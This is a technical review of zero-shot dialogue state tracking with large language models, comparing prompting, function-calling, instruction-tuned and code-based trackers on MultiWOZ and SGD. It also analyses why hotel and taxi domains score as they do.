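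The prompt first lists the slot names, each with a description in plain language. It then lists the permitted values for some categorical slots, including the yes/no ones, because users express these values in many different ways. It ends with an informal explanation of the task. Heck and colleagues developed the wording by trial and error on fewer than ten conversations from MultiWOZ's training set.

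The first message to ChatGPT contains this prompt and the first exchange of the conversation. Each later message contains only the next exchange. ChatGPT answers with the slots that are new or have changed, written in JSON, a text format for names and values that software can read. A short program extracts the JSON and adds it to the state:

state after turn t = update(state after turn t − 1, changes in turn t)

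For the Linden House conversation, the correct changes would be:

| Turn | Changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | hotel area: north; price range: cheap; parking: yes |
| 2 | hotel name: Linden House; people: 2; nights: 3; day: Friday |
| 3 | taxi departure: Linden House; destination: Playhouse; leave at: 18:45 |
| 4 | taxi leave at: 19:00 |

ChatGPT never receives the accumulated state, so in turn 3 it has to find the name of "the hotel" in the earlier messages.

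On the 1,000 test conversations of MultiWOZ 2.1, this prompt produced a JGA of 31.5% over the full state, while the best supervised trackers of the time scored close to 60%. The average over the five separate domains, a more lenient measure, was 56.4%. Heck and colleagues list a score of 46.7% on this measure for D3ST, the best earlier tracker trained only on other domains.

ChatGPT's largest gains over D3ST were on trains (about 22 points) and hotels (about 20). It reached 42.0% on hotels, while no other tracker in the comparison had passed 25% without synthetic or labelled hotel dialogues. Although ChatGPT had no example of a yes/no slot either, it could draw on its general knowledge of what people mean when they mention parking. Compared with TripPy, a supervised tracker from 2020, ChatGPT was better at tracking values that users stated directly but worse at tracking those that came from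 the assistant's turns or from another slot.

Heck and colleagues attribute these results to instruction tuning, training on human feedback, and scale, since ChatGPT's architecture is not fundamentally different from that of earlier trackers. They did not test these factors separately.

### A domain as a function

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling*, argue that chat models are better at continuing a conversation than at treating tracking as a separate exercise. Their method, FnCTOD, uses function calling, a feature that lets a chat model send a request to other software in a fixed format before it replies to the user. Each domain becomes a function, and each slot becomes one of its arguments. A shortened specification of the hotel domain, with three of its ten slots, might look like this:

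```json
{
  "name": "find_book_hotel",
  "description": "find and book a hotel",
  "arguments": [
    {"name": "area", "type": "string",
     "description": "part of town where the hotel is",
     "possible_values": ["north", "south", "east", "west", "centre"]},
    {"name": "pricerange", "type": "string",
     "description": "price budget of the hotel",
     "possible_values": ["cheap", "moderate", "expensive"]},
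    {"name": "parking", "type": "string",
     "description": "whether the user wants parking",
     "possible_values": ["yes", "no"]}
  ]
}
```

FnCTOD handles each turn in three steps:

1. The prompt gives a brief description of every function, and the model writes the name of the one it needs.
2. Software inserts the full specification of that function into the prompt, and the model writes the call with its arguments.
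3. The model writes its reply to the user.

After the visitor's first request, the correct call is:

```json
{"function": "find_book_hotel",
 "arguments": {"area": "north", "pricerange": "cheap", "parking": "yes"}}
```

The call stays in the conversation and serves as a pattern for later calls. In turn 2, the model repeats these three arguments and adds the hotel's name, the day, and the number of people and nights. FnCTOD therefore rewrites the whole state of a domain each time, whereas ChatGPT in Heck and colleagues' design returned only the changes.

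Li, Chen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models and several open ones on MultiWOZ 2.1:

| Model | Example conversations in the prompt | Average JGA per domain (%) | JGA over the full state (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 62.6 | 38.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 61.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned for FnCTOD | 0 | 59.5 | 37.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | 5 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 | 52.4 | 28.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5 | 49.3 | 25.7 |

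The open models had no training in function calling, so the team gave them five example conversations, selected by hand for each domain. Those models were therefore not strictly zero-shot. The two OpenAI models and the fine-tuned Llama received no examples.

Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 7,200 dialogues, 200 from each of 36 domains. They excluded MultiWOZ, although one of the source datasets also consists of restaurant searches. Fine-tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score by about ten points per domain and removed its need for examples. With 400 dialogues per domain instead of 200, the average fell from 59.5% to 56.2%, which they suspect is due to overfitting to the training domains.

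Much of FnCTOD's success comes from splitting the task into steps. When GPT-3.5 received the specifications of all domains at once and had to write the complete call in one step, its JGA over the full state was 30.2%, slightly below the 31.5% from Heck and colleagues' plain-language prompt. With separate steps, JGA rose to 38.6%, and shorter prompts cut the cost of the test from $13.32 to $8.97. The format of the specifications seems to matter less, since ordinary sentences worked about as well as JSON.

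Choosing the function first adds a step at which the model can make mistakes. GPT-4 chose correctly in 88.6% of cases, and supplying the right function raised its joint goal accuracy (JGA) from 38.7% to 44.4%. GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 95.5% of cases, and supplying the right function made almost no difference to its JGA.

### How many slots to request at once

Developers can also break the task down further by requesting one slot at a time. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards LLM-driven Dialogue State Tracking*, compared the two approaches with GPT-3.5 on MultiWOZ 2.2, a version with 49 slots. They measured average goal accuracy, here calculated over the slots whose values come up in the current turn:

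| Request | No example in the prompt (%) | One example in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One slot at a time | 95.9 | 91.9 |
| All slots at once | 81.5 | 73.3 |

When GPT-3.5 had to return every slot together, it often gave "none" for slots that had a value. Adding an example conversation made the results worse, apparently because the model treated the example as part of the conversation it had to track. With FnCTOD, by contrast, open models improved steadily with more examples. Those models had to learn an unfamiliar output format from the examples, while Feng and colleagues asked only for a value.

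GPT-3.5 reached a joint goal accuracy of 61.5% on MultiWOZ 2.2, 83.2% on MultiWOZ 2.4 and 84.8% on SGD when each request covered a single slot. In *A Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary Pipeline for Dialogue Understanding*, Safa and Şahin calculate that this approach would take 449,692 requests to cover 61 slots in the 7,372 turns of the MultiWOZ test set. Their method needs about 13,100. It first identifies the domains under discussion, then makes one request for each. The method is open-vocabulary, meaning the prompt describes the slots but does not list their permitted values.

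The first stage classifies the domain of the current turn, using that turn and everything before it. The prompt discourages the model from relying on single words, so that a request for a taxi to the hotel counts only as a taxi request. GPT-4-Turbo classified 96.0% of turns correctly on MultiWOZ 2.4 and 93.4% on SGD, where several domains, such as media and movies, are hard to tell apart.

For the second stage, Safa and Şahin tried two methods. One turns tracking into multiple-choice questions. The model extracts times, names, numbers and similar items from the user's message, and a program matches them to slots of the same type. The "18:45" in the visitor's third turn is a time, so it becomes a candidate for both the taxi's departure and arrival. The model then answers a question about each slot, with "18:45" and "none" as the options. To cover references to earlier turns, the program also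 adds earlier values of the same type, so Linden House becomes an option for the pickup point.

The other method uses a single prompt that the language model has helped to write. The model starts with a basic description of the task, produces an output, criticises it and revises the prompt. It repeats these steps until the changes become minor or it reaches a fixed limit. The final prompt contains the task, the slot descriptions and detailed rules, such as how to record that the user has no preference.

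Stronger models benefited more from the detailed prompt. On MultiWOZ 2.1, with the correct domains supplied, GPT-4-Turbo reached a joint goal accuracy of 84.0% with the detailed prompt and 75.2% with multiple-choice questions. Mixtral, a smaller open model, did better with the questions, scoring 51.1% compared with 45.5% for the detailed prompt. GPT-4-Turbo's score with the detailed prompt fell to 77.1% when the pipeline had to identify the domains itself. Adding the permitted values to the prompt raised Llama 3's score from 70.0% to 76.4%, but GPT-4-Turbo's by only two points.

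Even 77.1% is about twice the 38.7% that FnCTOD achieved with a similar version of GPT-4 on the same test conversations. Part of this difference probably comes from scoring, because Safa and Şahin accept values that nearly match. Their scores also change surprisingly little between MultiWOZ 2.1 and 2.4, although annotators corrected the test labels for version 2.4. GPT-4-Turbo rises only from 84.0% to 86.3%, while D3ST, trained on all domains, rises from 57.8% to 75.9%. Safa and Şahin suggest that large models cope better with noise, but a correct prediction still counts as an error when the label is wrong, so an accurate tracker should gain a good deal from corrected labels. The pipeline's scores are therefore best compared with one another, not with those of other systems.

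A direct comparison with Feng and colleagues' prompts gives a more mixed result. Using GPT-3.5 on MultiWOZ 2.2, the pipeline reached an average goal accuracy of 91.0%, higher than the 81.5% for requesting all slots at once but lower than the 95.9% for requesting them one by one.

### Instruction tuning for tracking itself

ChatGPT was instruction-tuned for general use. Feng and colleagues also instruction-tuned a smaller model for tracking alone, which companies could run on their own computers. Their tracker, LDST, uses Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, LLaMA. Low-rank adaptation reduces the resources needed for training by changing only 8.4 million parameters, or 0.12% of the total.

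In each training example, the model must give the value of one slot, and a program randomly varies the prompt. The program picks one of two instruction templates, includes the slot's description half the time, and includes its permitted values, if any, half the time. This variation is meant to keep LDST from depending on one style of prompt, and it also prepares the model for schemas that lack a description or a value list. With full training, LDST averaged 75.0% JGA across three datasets, compared with 72.9% for instruction tuning with one fixed template.

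In the leave-one-domain-out test on MultiWOZ 2.0, LDST averaged 75.0%, nearly 28 points above the 47.4% that Feng and colleagues list for D3ST. They also trained LDST on SGD and tested it on MultiWOZ 2.4, where it scored 31.6%, less than three points above D3ST's 28.9%. The absolute scores from the two tests are not comparable, because the first test averages over single domains and the second covers the full state. But since LDST's lead was so much smaller in the second test, much of its advantage in the first may have come from training on other MultiWOZ domains, which share the held-out domain's slot names, annotation conventions and style of conversation.

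*ESAinsTOD* (2026) also tests transfer to an entirely new dataset. In every turn, its model, a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, identifies the domain, tracks the state, decides what to do and writes a reply. Training uses instructions that match each dataset's annotations, so the model learns to perform only the tasks that the prompt requests. Once the model has named the domain, software adds that domain's schema to the conversation, and the model writes the state using the schema's slot names. The model's earlier outputs stay in the context, as they would in a real system.

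After training on five other datasets, including SGD, *ESAinsTOD* scored 26.9% on MultiWOZ 2.1. It can be compared with four other results from systems without any MultiWOZ training, as JGA over the full state:

| System | Language model | Training on tracking | MultiWOZ version | JGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heck and colleagues' prompt | ChatGPT | none | 2.1 | 31.5 |
| FnCTOD | GPT-4 | none | 2.1 | 38.7 |
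| FnCTOD | Llama 2 13B | 36 domains from other datasets | 2.1 | 37.7 |
| LDST | LLaMA 7B | SGD | 2.4 | 31.6 |
| ESAinsTOD | Llama 2 7B | five other datasets | 2.1 | 26.9 |

All five scores are below 40%, even though the systems differ greatly in method and size. GPT-3.5 scored much higher in Feng and colleagues' test with one request per slot, so a model without MultiWOZ training does not always score this low. With MultiWOZ in its training data, *ESAinsTOD* reached 58.7%. With only 5% of the MultiWOZ training data, or roughly 420 conversations, it reached 50.4% on version 2.0. A few hundred conversations therefore supplied much of what *ESAinsTOD* lacked, probably including how MultiWOZ's annotators recorded a state.

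*ESAinsTOD*'s own earlier mistakes also lowered its 26.9% score, which rose to 63.0% when the correct states of previous turns replaced its own. Removing the schema from training and testing lowered the 26.9% to 7.1%, while removing the task instructions lowered it to 14.8%. The first drop is unsurprising, because a model without the schema must produce MultiWOZ's slot names, such as "pricerange", without being given them before it can get any credit for the values.

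### Running the state as code

A schema in the prompt lists the slot names the model should use, but the model can still produce others. *PyTOD* (2025), from researchers at Apple and the University of Cambridge, adds a check by having its tracker write short Python statements, which software executes in a simulated version of the service. If a statement does not fit the service, the software requests a correction.

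Suppose the visitor orders her taxi and the tracker writes `taxi.pickup_point = "Linden House"`, but the schema calls that slot `departure`. The software detects the unknown name and sends a multiple-choice question to a second language model, called the schema supervisor. The question lists the taxi schema's slots with their descriptions, plus a "none of these" option. If the supervisor picks `departure`, the software corrects the statement. The supervisor is Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5 with 3 billion parameters, and it needs no training for this task.

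Another check looks for missing values. If the assistant has just requested a departure time and the tracker's statement does not set one, the software prompts the tracker to find the time in the conversation. It can also correct a value that the tracker put in the wrong slot, if the value matches the answer exactly.

The program retains the existing state, so the tracker writes only what has changed. When the visitor reschedules her taxi from 18:45 to 19:00, the tracker writes a single statement to update the time. Values that the assistant supplied, such as the hotel's name, come from the database result, so the tracker does not have to copy them from the text.

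The tracker itself is a smaller Flan-T5 that the researchers fine-tuned on SGD, which makes *PyTOD* a specialised system with help from a general one. These are the results for the version with 780 million parameters:

| Version | JGA, all services (%) | JGA, unseen services (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 74.1 | 68.6 |
| Slot names checked | 80.6 | 77.0 |
| Slot names and missing values checked | 82.2 | 78.9 |

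In *PyTOD*, checking slot names added 8.4 points on unseen services but only about one point on seen ones, whose slot names were already in the tracker's training data. On unseen services, the tracker had often interpreted the user's request correctly but written a slot name from a similar service in that data. The check adds only about 15% to the running time, but it cannot catch a wrong value in a valid slot. Like most work on SGD, *PyTOD* also assumes that the system is told which service the user is discussing.

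### Can a general model replace a specialised tracker?

Heck and colleagues concluded from their ChatGPT test that general-purpose models could not simply replace specialised trackers. They argued that even the most careful prompt cannot guarantee that a model will interpret its input as intended, produce the required output, or behave consistently on similar inputs. They also cited the cost of running very large models and the higher accuracy of specialised systems on most tasks. They expected general models to be more useful as helpers, for example by labelling training data or taking over when a request falls outside a specialised tracker's domains.

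Later work has largely answered the objection about output format. Function calling gives the model a fixed structure to fill in, and *PyTOD* rejects slot names that are not in the schema. *ESAinsTOD* rarely produces output that its software cannot parse, even with smaller models, and replaces any such output with an empty structure. None of these measures guarantees that the content is right, since a function call for a taxi at the wrong time is still valid.

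The evidence on consistency is more mixed. Training on varied wording makes a tracker less sensitive to the prompt. Across six prompts, Feng and colleagues found a mean variance of 0.04 in LDST's results, against 0.78 for their LLaMA baseline. *PyTOD* is also more consistent from one turn to the next than a D3ST model of the same size. When a turn counts as correct only if all earlier turns of the same task were also right, PyTOD's JGA drops by 3.8 points and D3ST's by 8.8. Both trackers had task-specific training, so these results do not show that a prompt alone can make a general model consistent.

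*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) tested consistency more directly, in eight general instruction-tuned open models that work straight from the conversation without writing down a state. (This is Larry Heck, not the Michael Heck who led the ChatGPT study.) One test used pairs of conversations that mention the same two values for a slot and differ only in a final cue that shows which one applies. A model passed a pair only if it chose correctly in both conversations. The pass rate ranged from 2.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and larger models generally did better.

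Dokme and Heck traced part of the problem to the way these models retain information. A conventional tracker overwrites 18:45 when the visitor moves her taxi to 19:00. In a language model, the representation of 18:45 remains where she first typed it, and later words cannot change it. The researchers prevented the model from using that part of the conversation and measured how much its preference for the original value fell. The drop was largest while the value was still current, averaging 14.7 on a logarithmic scale. It was still 6.3 after the user had replaced the value, so the outdated mention continued to affect the model.

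A small additional controller compares the model's database query with signals from inside the model about which slots are active. Where the two disagree, it adds or removes conditions, taking the values from the conversation. Across five models, this raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8% to 62.1% and the share of successfully completed tasks from 27.2% to 37.1%. This shows that the models often had the necessary information but did not use it. However, the controller learns to read those signals from labelled MultiWOZ conversations, so it is not a solution for a domain without data.

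Cost is now a weaker objection, because LDST has 7 billion parameters and *PyTOD*'s tracker fewer than 1 billion, and both do well on SGD. However, both are specialised trackers built from general-purpose models, which is closer to the role Heck and colleagues predicted than to general-purpose models replacing specialised trackers outright. *PyTOD*, for example, uses Flan-T5 without further training to correct slot names, and this helps most on services the specialised tracker has not seen.

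The accuracy results conflict. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 with one request per slot beat the specialised LDST on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. It also beat the best earlier specialised tracker on MultiWOZ 2.4, but not on MultiWOZ 2.2 or SGD. GPT-4 with FnCTOD, however, scored 20 points below the version of *ESAinsTOD* trained on MultiWOZ. Both GPT models date from 2023, and Dokme and Heck's 2026 study used open models of modest size, so these results do not establish how the strongest current models would compare.

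## Which domains transfer well, and why?

Scores vary widely across the five held-out MultiWOZ domains. TRADE averaged 25.6% in 2019, but scored 60.6% on taxis and at most 22.4% on each of the other four domains. Most of the progress since then has been on those four.

The table below gives zero-shot JGA for each domain. The TRADE scores are on MultiWOZ 2.0, and the rest are on version 2.1. In *Diverse and Effective Synthetic Data Generation for Adaptable Zero-Shot Dialogue State Tracking*, Finch and Choi (2024) trained Llama 2 first on D0T, a set of machine-written conversations from about 1,000 domains, and then on four MultiWOZ domains. The newest scores for prompted models come from *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*, where Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested five general-purpose models with a prompt based on the one Heck and colleagues wrote for ChatGPT.

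| System | Year | Language model | Hotel | Restaurant | Train | Attraction | Taxi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 2019 | none | 13.7 | 11.5 | 22.4 | 19.9 | 60.6 | 25.6 |
| Handwritten questions | 2021 | GPT-2 medium | 24.4 | 26.2 | 29.1 | 31.3 | 59.6 | 34.1 |
| TransferQA | 2021 | T5-large | 22.7 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 31.3 | 61.9 | 35.8 |
| Plain-language prompt | 2023 | ChatGPT | 42.0 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 52.7 | 70.9 | 56.4 |
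| FnCTOD | 2024 | GPT-4 | 45.2 | 63.2 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 76.4 | 62.6 |
| FnCTOD | 2024 | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 46.8 | 60.3 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| D0T, then MultiWOZ | 2024 | Llama 2 13B | 43.8 | 64.7 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| HiCoLoRA | 2025 | PPTOD-small | 20.4 | 31.0 | 44.5 | 38.9 | 68.9 | 40.8 |
| HiCoLoRA | 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B | 44.0 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 62.0 |
| Plain-language prompt | 2025 | GPT-4o | 46.0 | 55.1 | 61.9 | 56.8 | 69.3 | 57.8 |
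| Plain-language prompt | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.5 | 55.8 | 74.0 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 62.1 |
| Plain-language prompt | 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3 | 24.4 | 28.0 | 36.7 | 61.9 | 35.3 |

Each figure in the table comes from the paper that first reported it. In their comparison of large models, Zhang and colleagues put several scores under the wrong domains; ChatGPT's 70.9% for taxis, for example, appears under trains. The newest models in the table date from 2024, so it doesn't show how current ones would score. *GEM* (2026) presents a tracker and a newer zero-shot test, in which Llama 3.1 8B scores 10.3% on MultiWOZ 2.2. That figure is for the full state, however, whereas Song and colleagues' 28.0% for the same model is an average over single domains.

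Hotels have the lowest score in ten of the twelve rows, and taxis have the highest in ten.

### Why hotels score lowest

The usual explanation is that several hotel slots, including parking, internet and stars, occur in no other MultiWOZ domain. But hotels are also the hardest domain for a tracker that has trained on them. Wu and colleagues trained TRADE on each domain separately with all of its data, which gives a reference point for the zero-shot scores:

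| Domain | Trained on the domain (%) | Zero-shot (%) | Zero-shot as a share of trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 55.5 | 13.7 | 25% |
| Restaurant | 65.4 | 11.5 | 18% |
| Train | 77.7 | 22.4 | 29% |
| Attraction | 71.6 | 19.9 | 28% |
| Taxi | 76.1 | 60.6 | 80% |

Relative to what TRADE could achieve with training data, hotels transferred almost as well as trains and attractions, and restaurants transferred worst.

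Hotels are difficult partly because JGA requires every slot to be right and they have ten. Li, Chen and colleagues, who built FnCTOD, also report slot F1, which scores values one at a time. It combines the share of predicted values that are correct with the share of true values that the tracker found, and gives no credit for correctly leaving a slot empty.

| Domain | Slots | GPT-4: JGA | GPT-4: slot F1 | Fine-tuned Llama 2: JGA | Fine-tuned Llama 2: slot F1 |
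|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 10 | 45.2 | 85.1 | 46.8 | 85.4 |
| Restaurant | 7 | 63.2 | 91.1 | 60.3 | 88.7 |
| Train | 6 | 69.5 | 90.2 | 60.9 | 89.9 |
| Taxi | 4 | 76.4 | 87.7 | 67.5 | 80.4 |
| Attraction | 3 | 58.8 | 81.8 | 62.2 | 85.0 |

Hotels are no longer last for either model when scored on slot F1. GPT-4's slot F1 was slightly higher on hotels than on attractions, although its JGA was almost 14 points lower on hotels. So for these two models, much of the hotel domain's low JGA comes from its number of slots. Slot F1 on hotels is still about five points lower than on trains, which have six slots, so some difficulty specific to hotels probably remains.

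### What a taxi score of 59% measures

The fine-tuned Llama 2 has both its highest JGA and its lowest slot F1 in the taxi domain. This could happen if the model correctly leaves the taxi slots empty in many turns, since those turns raise JGA but aren't included in F1.

The early taxi scores are also suspiciously similar. Li and colleagues list MultiWOZ 2.1 scores for five trackers: TRADE, two other earlier systems and two sizes of GPT-2. The trackers' restaurant scores range from 12.6% to 26.2%, but their taxi scores all fall between 59.1% and 59.6%.

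Wu and colleagues explain TRADE's result on taxis by the similarity between taxis and trains, whose slots take similar values. Campagna, Foryciarz and colleagues (2020), in *Zero-Shot Transfer Learning with Synthesized Data for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking*, found that all four taxi slots have a counterpart in the train domain. However, the same four slots have a counterpart when trains are the held-out domain, and the remaining two train slots, day and number of people, also occur in the hotel and restaurant domains. TRADE still scored only 22.4% on trains, so shared slots alone don't explain why taxis transferred better.

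A tracker might reach 59% in the taxi domain by always answering "none". Wu and colleagues did not report that score, but some of their other results support this possibility. When they trained TRADE from scratch on 1% of the taxi data, about 17 conversations, it scored 60.4%, almost the same as the zero-shot tracker. On trains, the same experiment gave 44.2%, twice the zero-shot score.

TRADE's zero-shot slot accuracy on taxis was 73.9%. Since all four slots are right in 60.6% of turns, the average share of correct slots in the remaining turns must be

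(73.9 − 60.6) / (100 − 60.6) ≈ 34%

That is fewer than one and a half slots out of four. A tracker that left every slot empty would do about as well, because it would get one slot in four right once the user had given both places and one time, and more before then.

When Lin and colleagues gave TransferQA a perfect slot gate, which tells it exactly which slots have a value, its taxi score rose only from 61.9% to 63.2%. With a perfect gate, every turn with an empty taxi state is automatically right, so such turns can make up at most 63.2% of the test. A tracker that always answered "none" could therefore score no higher than that. This limit is consistent with 59% but does not establish it.

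If later papers count the same turns, a tracker that scores clearly above 63.2% must have understood some taxi requests. GPT-4 (76.4%), ChatGPT (70.9%) and D3ST (78.4%, as listed by Heck and colleagues) all score that high. Heck and colleagues consider taxis a challenging domain because users often request a ride between places they have already discussed, so the tracker has to take the values from other slots.

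Some capable models score below 59%. Before any training on D0T, Finch and Choi's Llama 2 scored 44.8% on taxis and their 11-billion-parameter T5 model scored only 27.2%. Song and colleagues measured 46.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. These models may fill taxi slots too readily, or the teams may have counted different turns. Either way, a higher taxi score does not necessarily mean that a tracker is better at interpreting taxi requests.

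### The pattern on SGD

SGD has more domains than MultiWOZ. The table below gives JGA in per cent. The baseline is Rastogi and colleagues' 2019 tracker, which they trained on the whole SGD training set. Lin and colleagues trained TransferQA on no dialogues, and Zhang and colleagues held out the tested domain when they trained HiCoLoRA.

| Domain | In SGD's training set | SGD baseline (2019) | TransferQA (2021) | HiCoLoRA (2025) |
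|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | no | 57.7 | 58.3 | – |
| Messaging | no | 10.2 | 13.3 | 67.8 |
| Payment | no | 11.5 | 24.7 | 27.0 |
| Trains | no | 13.6 | 17.4 | 56.0 |
| Buses | yes | 9.7 | 15.9 | 54.2 |
| Events | yes | 23.5 | 15.6 | 55.0 |
| Flights | yes | 23.9 | 3.6 | 30.6 |
| Homes | yes | 18.9 | 31.7 | – |
| Hotels | yes | 28.9 | 13.5 | – |
| Media | yes | 18.0 | 30.2 | 76.2 |
| Movies | yes | 37.8 | 24.0 | – |
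| Music | yes | 15.5 | 8.9 | 35.5 |
| Rental cars | yes | 8.6 | 10.8 | – |
| Restaurants | yes | 22.8 | 16.3 | – |
| Ride sharing | yes | 17.0 | 31.2 | – |
| Services | yes | 40.9 | 37.2 | – |
| Travel | yes | 41.5 | 14.0 | – |
| Weather | yes | 62.0 | 40.3 | – |

Training on a domain helped on the whole. The baseline beat TransferQA in nine of the 14 domains it had trained on and in none of the other four. But training did not guarantee a good result, since the baseline's lowest score, 8.6%, was for rental cars, which were in its training data.

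Neither hotels nor ride sharing, the closest equivalent to taxis, stands out on SGD. TransferQA did worse on flights, music and rental cars than on hotels, and it scored 31.2% on ride sharing, half its score on MultiWOZ taxis. The two domains have different slots, but SGD's scoring also counts only the service under discussion, so one would expect this gap if much of the MultiWOZ taxi score came from turns before the user mentioned a taxi.

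HiCoLoRA's scores range from 27.0% on payments to 76.2% on media. Zhang and colleagues attribute the media result to patterns that media shares with other domains, which their method is designed to find. They support this by comparing HiCoLoRA with DualLoRA, but DualLoRA also did best on media, at 69.7%, even though it doesn't group similar domains. The media domain itself is probably easy.

### Shared names or shared meanings?

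TRADE's results for individual slots are the most direct evidence that overlap matters. When either restaurants or hotels were held out, it carried over the slots for people, area, price range and day. It had great difficulty with the restaurant food slot, which no other domain has. Wu and colleagues left empty slots out of this analysis, so correct "none" answers cannot explain the difference.

The slots that carried over had familiar names, meanings and values all at once, so TRADE's results cannot show which of these the tracker relied on. For example, "area" means the same thing for a restaurant and a hotel, and "north" is a possible answer for both.

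Li and colleagues' synonym test comes closer. In that test, full questions scored 6 points higher than short labels with unfamiliar names. This shows that a GPT-2 tracker can do without the original names if a question explains the slot, but not how much those names would have helped, because the zero-shot comparison had no version that used them as labels. The questions also reuse wording across domains, so a question about the price range a user wants for a hotel will resemble the restaurant question a tracker was trained to answer.

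Zhang and colleagues tried removing the similar domains altogether. They excluded MultiWOZ's taxis and trains and SGD's buses and trains from HiCoLoRA's training data, then tested it on those four:

| Test domain | Usual training (%) | No taxis, trains or buses in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi (MultiWOZ) | 68.6 | 62.8 |
| Train (MultiWOZ) | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| Buses (SGD) | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Trains (SGD) | 55.8 | 51.3 |

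Removing every closely related domain from the training data lowered each domain's score by four to six points. In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained HiCoLoRA on SGD instead of MultiWOZ, and its average on the MultiWOZ domains fell only from 40.8% to 38.8%. Hotels went from 20.4% to 19.0% and restaurants from 31.0% to 30.4%. So for this tracker, the training domains seem to matter much less than the test domain.

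However, HiCoLoRA's base model had already trained on task-oriented dialogues, so removing a domain from the later training may not have made it new to the model. Zhang and colleagues also do not list SGD's flights domain, which involves departures and destinations too, among their exclusions. Performance without any related domain in training could therefore fall further than these figures show.

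### Does a larger model help with the hardest domains?

Li and colleagues found that using a larger GPT-2 raised scores on held-out domains by an average of 4.8 points. Attractions gained the most (7.6 points), followed by hotels (5.9), restaurants (5.1) and trains (4.7). Taxis gained only half a point, which would make sense if most of the taxi score required little understanding.

Other model families give a less encouraging picture for hotels. Li, Chen and colleagues ran FnCTOD with three sizes of Llama 2, each with five example conversations in the prompt:

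| Llama 2 parameters | Hotel | Restaurant | Train | Attraction | Taxi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.5 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 42.6 | 63.2 | 43.4 |
| 13 billion | 29.5 | 48.9 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 64.7 | 49.3 |
| 70 billion | 34.0 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 50.7 | 66.1 | 52.4 |

A tenfold increase in model size added 17 points on restaurants but fewer than four on hotels. Finch and Choi found a similar pattern with T5 on MultiWOZ 2.4, where going from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters raised the score on trains from 55.8% to 68.2% but the score on hotels only from 26.0% to 27.6%.

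Even the average score does not always rise with model size. Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 57.7% in the same FnCTOD test, well above the largest Llama 2, and led it by four points on hotels. The two models differ in both initial training and later tuning, so the comparison does not show which of these made up for Zephyr's smaller size.

### More domains in training

Li and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would help. They added an equal number of examples from SGD to their MultiWOZ training data, after removing the held-out domain from both. With the smaller GPT-2, the average rose by 3.5 points. Trains gained 7.8 points and attractions 5.9, but hotels gained 3.0 and restaurants less than one. SGD still contained buses and flights when trains were held out, so the gain on trains may come more from similar domains than from variety.

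Finch and Choi set out to test variety on a much larger scale. They suspected that trackers were failing on new slots because the usual training sets cover so few: by their count, MultiWOZ has 24 distinct slot names and SGD has 214. D0T has 173,572, spread over 1,003 domains with five conversations each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the data in four stages:

1. GPT-3.5 proposed scenarios for conversations, 100 at a time, and a program removed near-duplicates until about 1,000 remained.
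2. For each scenario, it listed the kinds of information that might come up and then wrote conversations with specific details.
3. GPT-4 turned the information in each turn into questions and answers, which GPT-3.5 converted into slot names and values.
4. GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each slot, with a few example values.

The labels in D0T are noisy; three people checked 60 turns and judged 82% of the slot values correct. A Llama 2 model trained on D0T alone averaged only 23.6% on MultiWOZ 2.4. However, training on D0T before training on four MultiWOZ domains raised the average from 59.2% to 65.9%.

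Finch and Choi then separated variety from similarity. They repeated the experiment with SGD as the first stage, and again with each dataset stripped of domains resembling those in MultiWOZ. For D0T, this meant going through all 1,003 domains by hand and removing any mainly about hotels, restaurants, attractions, taxis, trains or travel planning. These are the results for Llama 2 on MultiWOZ 2.4:

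| First stage of training | Hotel | Restaurant | Train | Attraction | Taxi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 62.2 | 49.1 | 59.2 |
| SGD | 51.6 | 76.8 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 53.5 | 65.1 |
| SGD, similar domains removed | 45.1 | 77.0 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 46.8 | 61.8 |
| D0T | 56.4 | 76.0 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 54.7 | 65.9 |
| D0T, similar domains removed | 53.9 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 78.8 | 53.0 | 66.3 |

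SGD no longer helped on hotels once its similar domains were removed, but D0T still gave a gain of nine points without any hotel domain. This is the best evidence that variety itself helps with new slots, although parking or internet access could still come up in a D0T conversation about something else. The gains on restaurants and attractions remained after filtering in both datasets, so those domains seem to benefit from almost any extra training in tracking.

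D0T's benefit depends on how the model is trained. When Finch and Choi froze the weights of an 11-billion-parameter T5 and trained small low-rank additions, D0T added 8.6 points to a weak baseline of 47.1%. That result was 1.9 points above the best T5 that had not seen D0T. When they updated all the weights, D0T lowered the average from 53.8% to 52.4%, perhaps because the model learned the errors in the labels and forgot some of its earlier knowledge.

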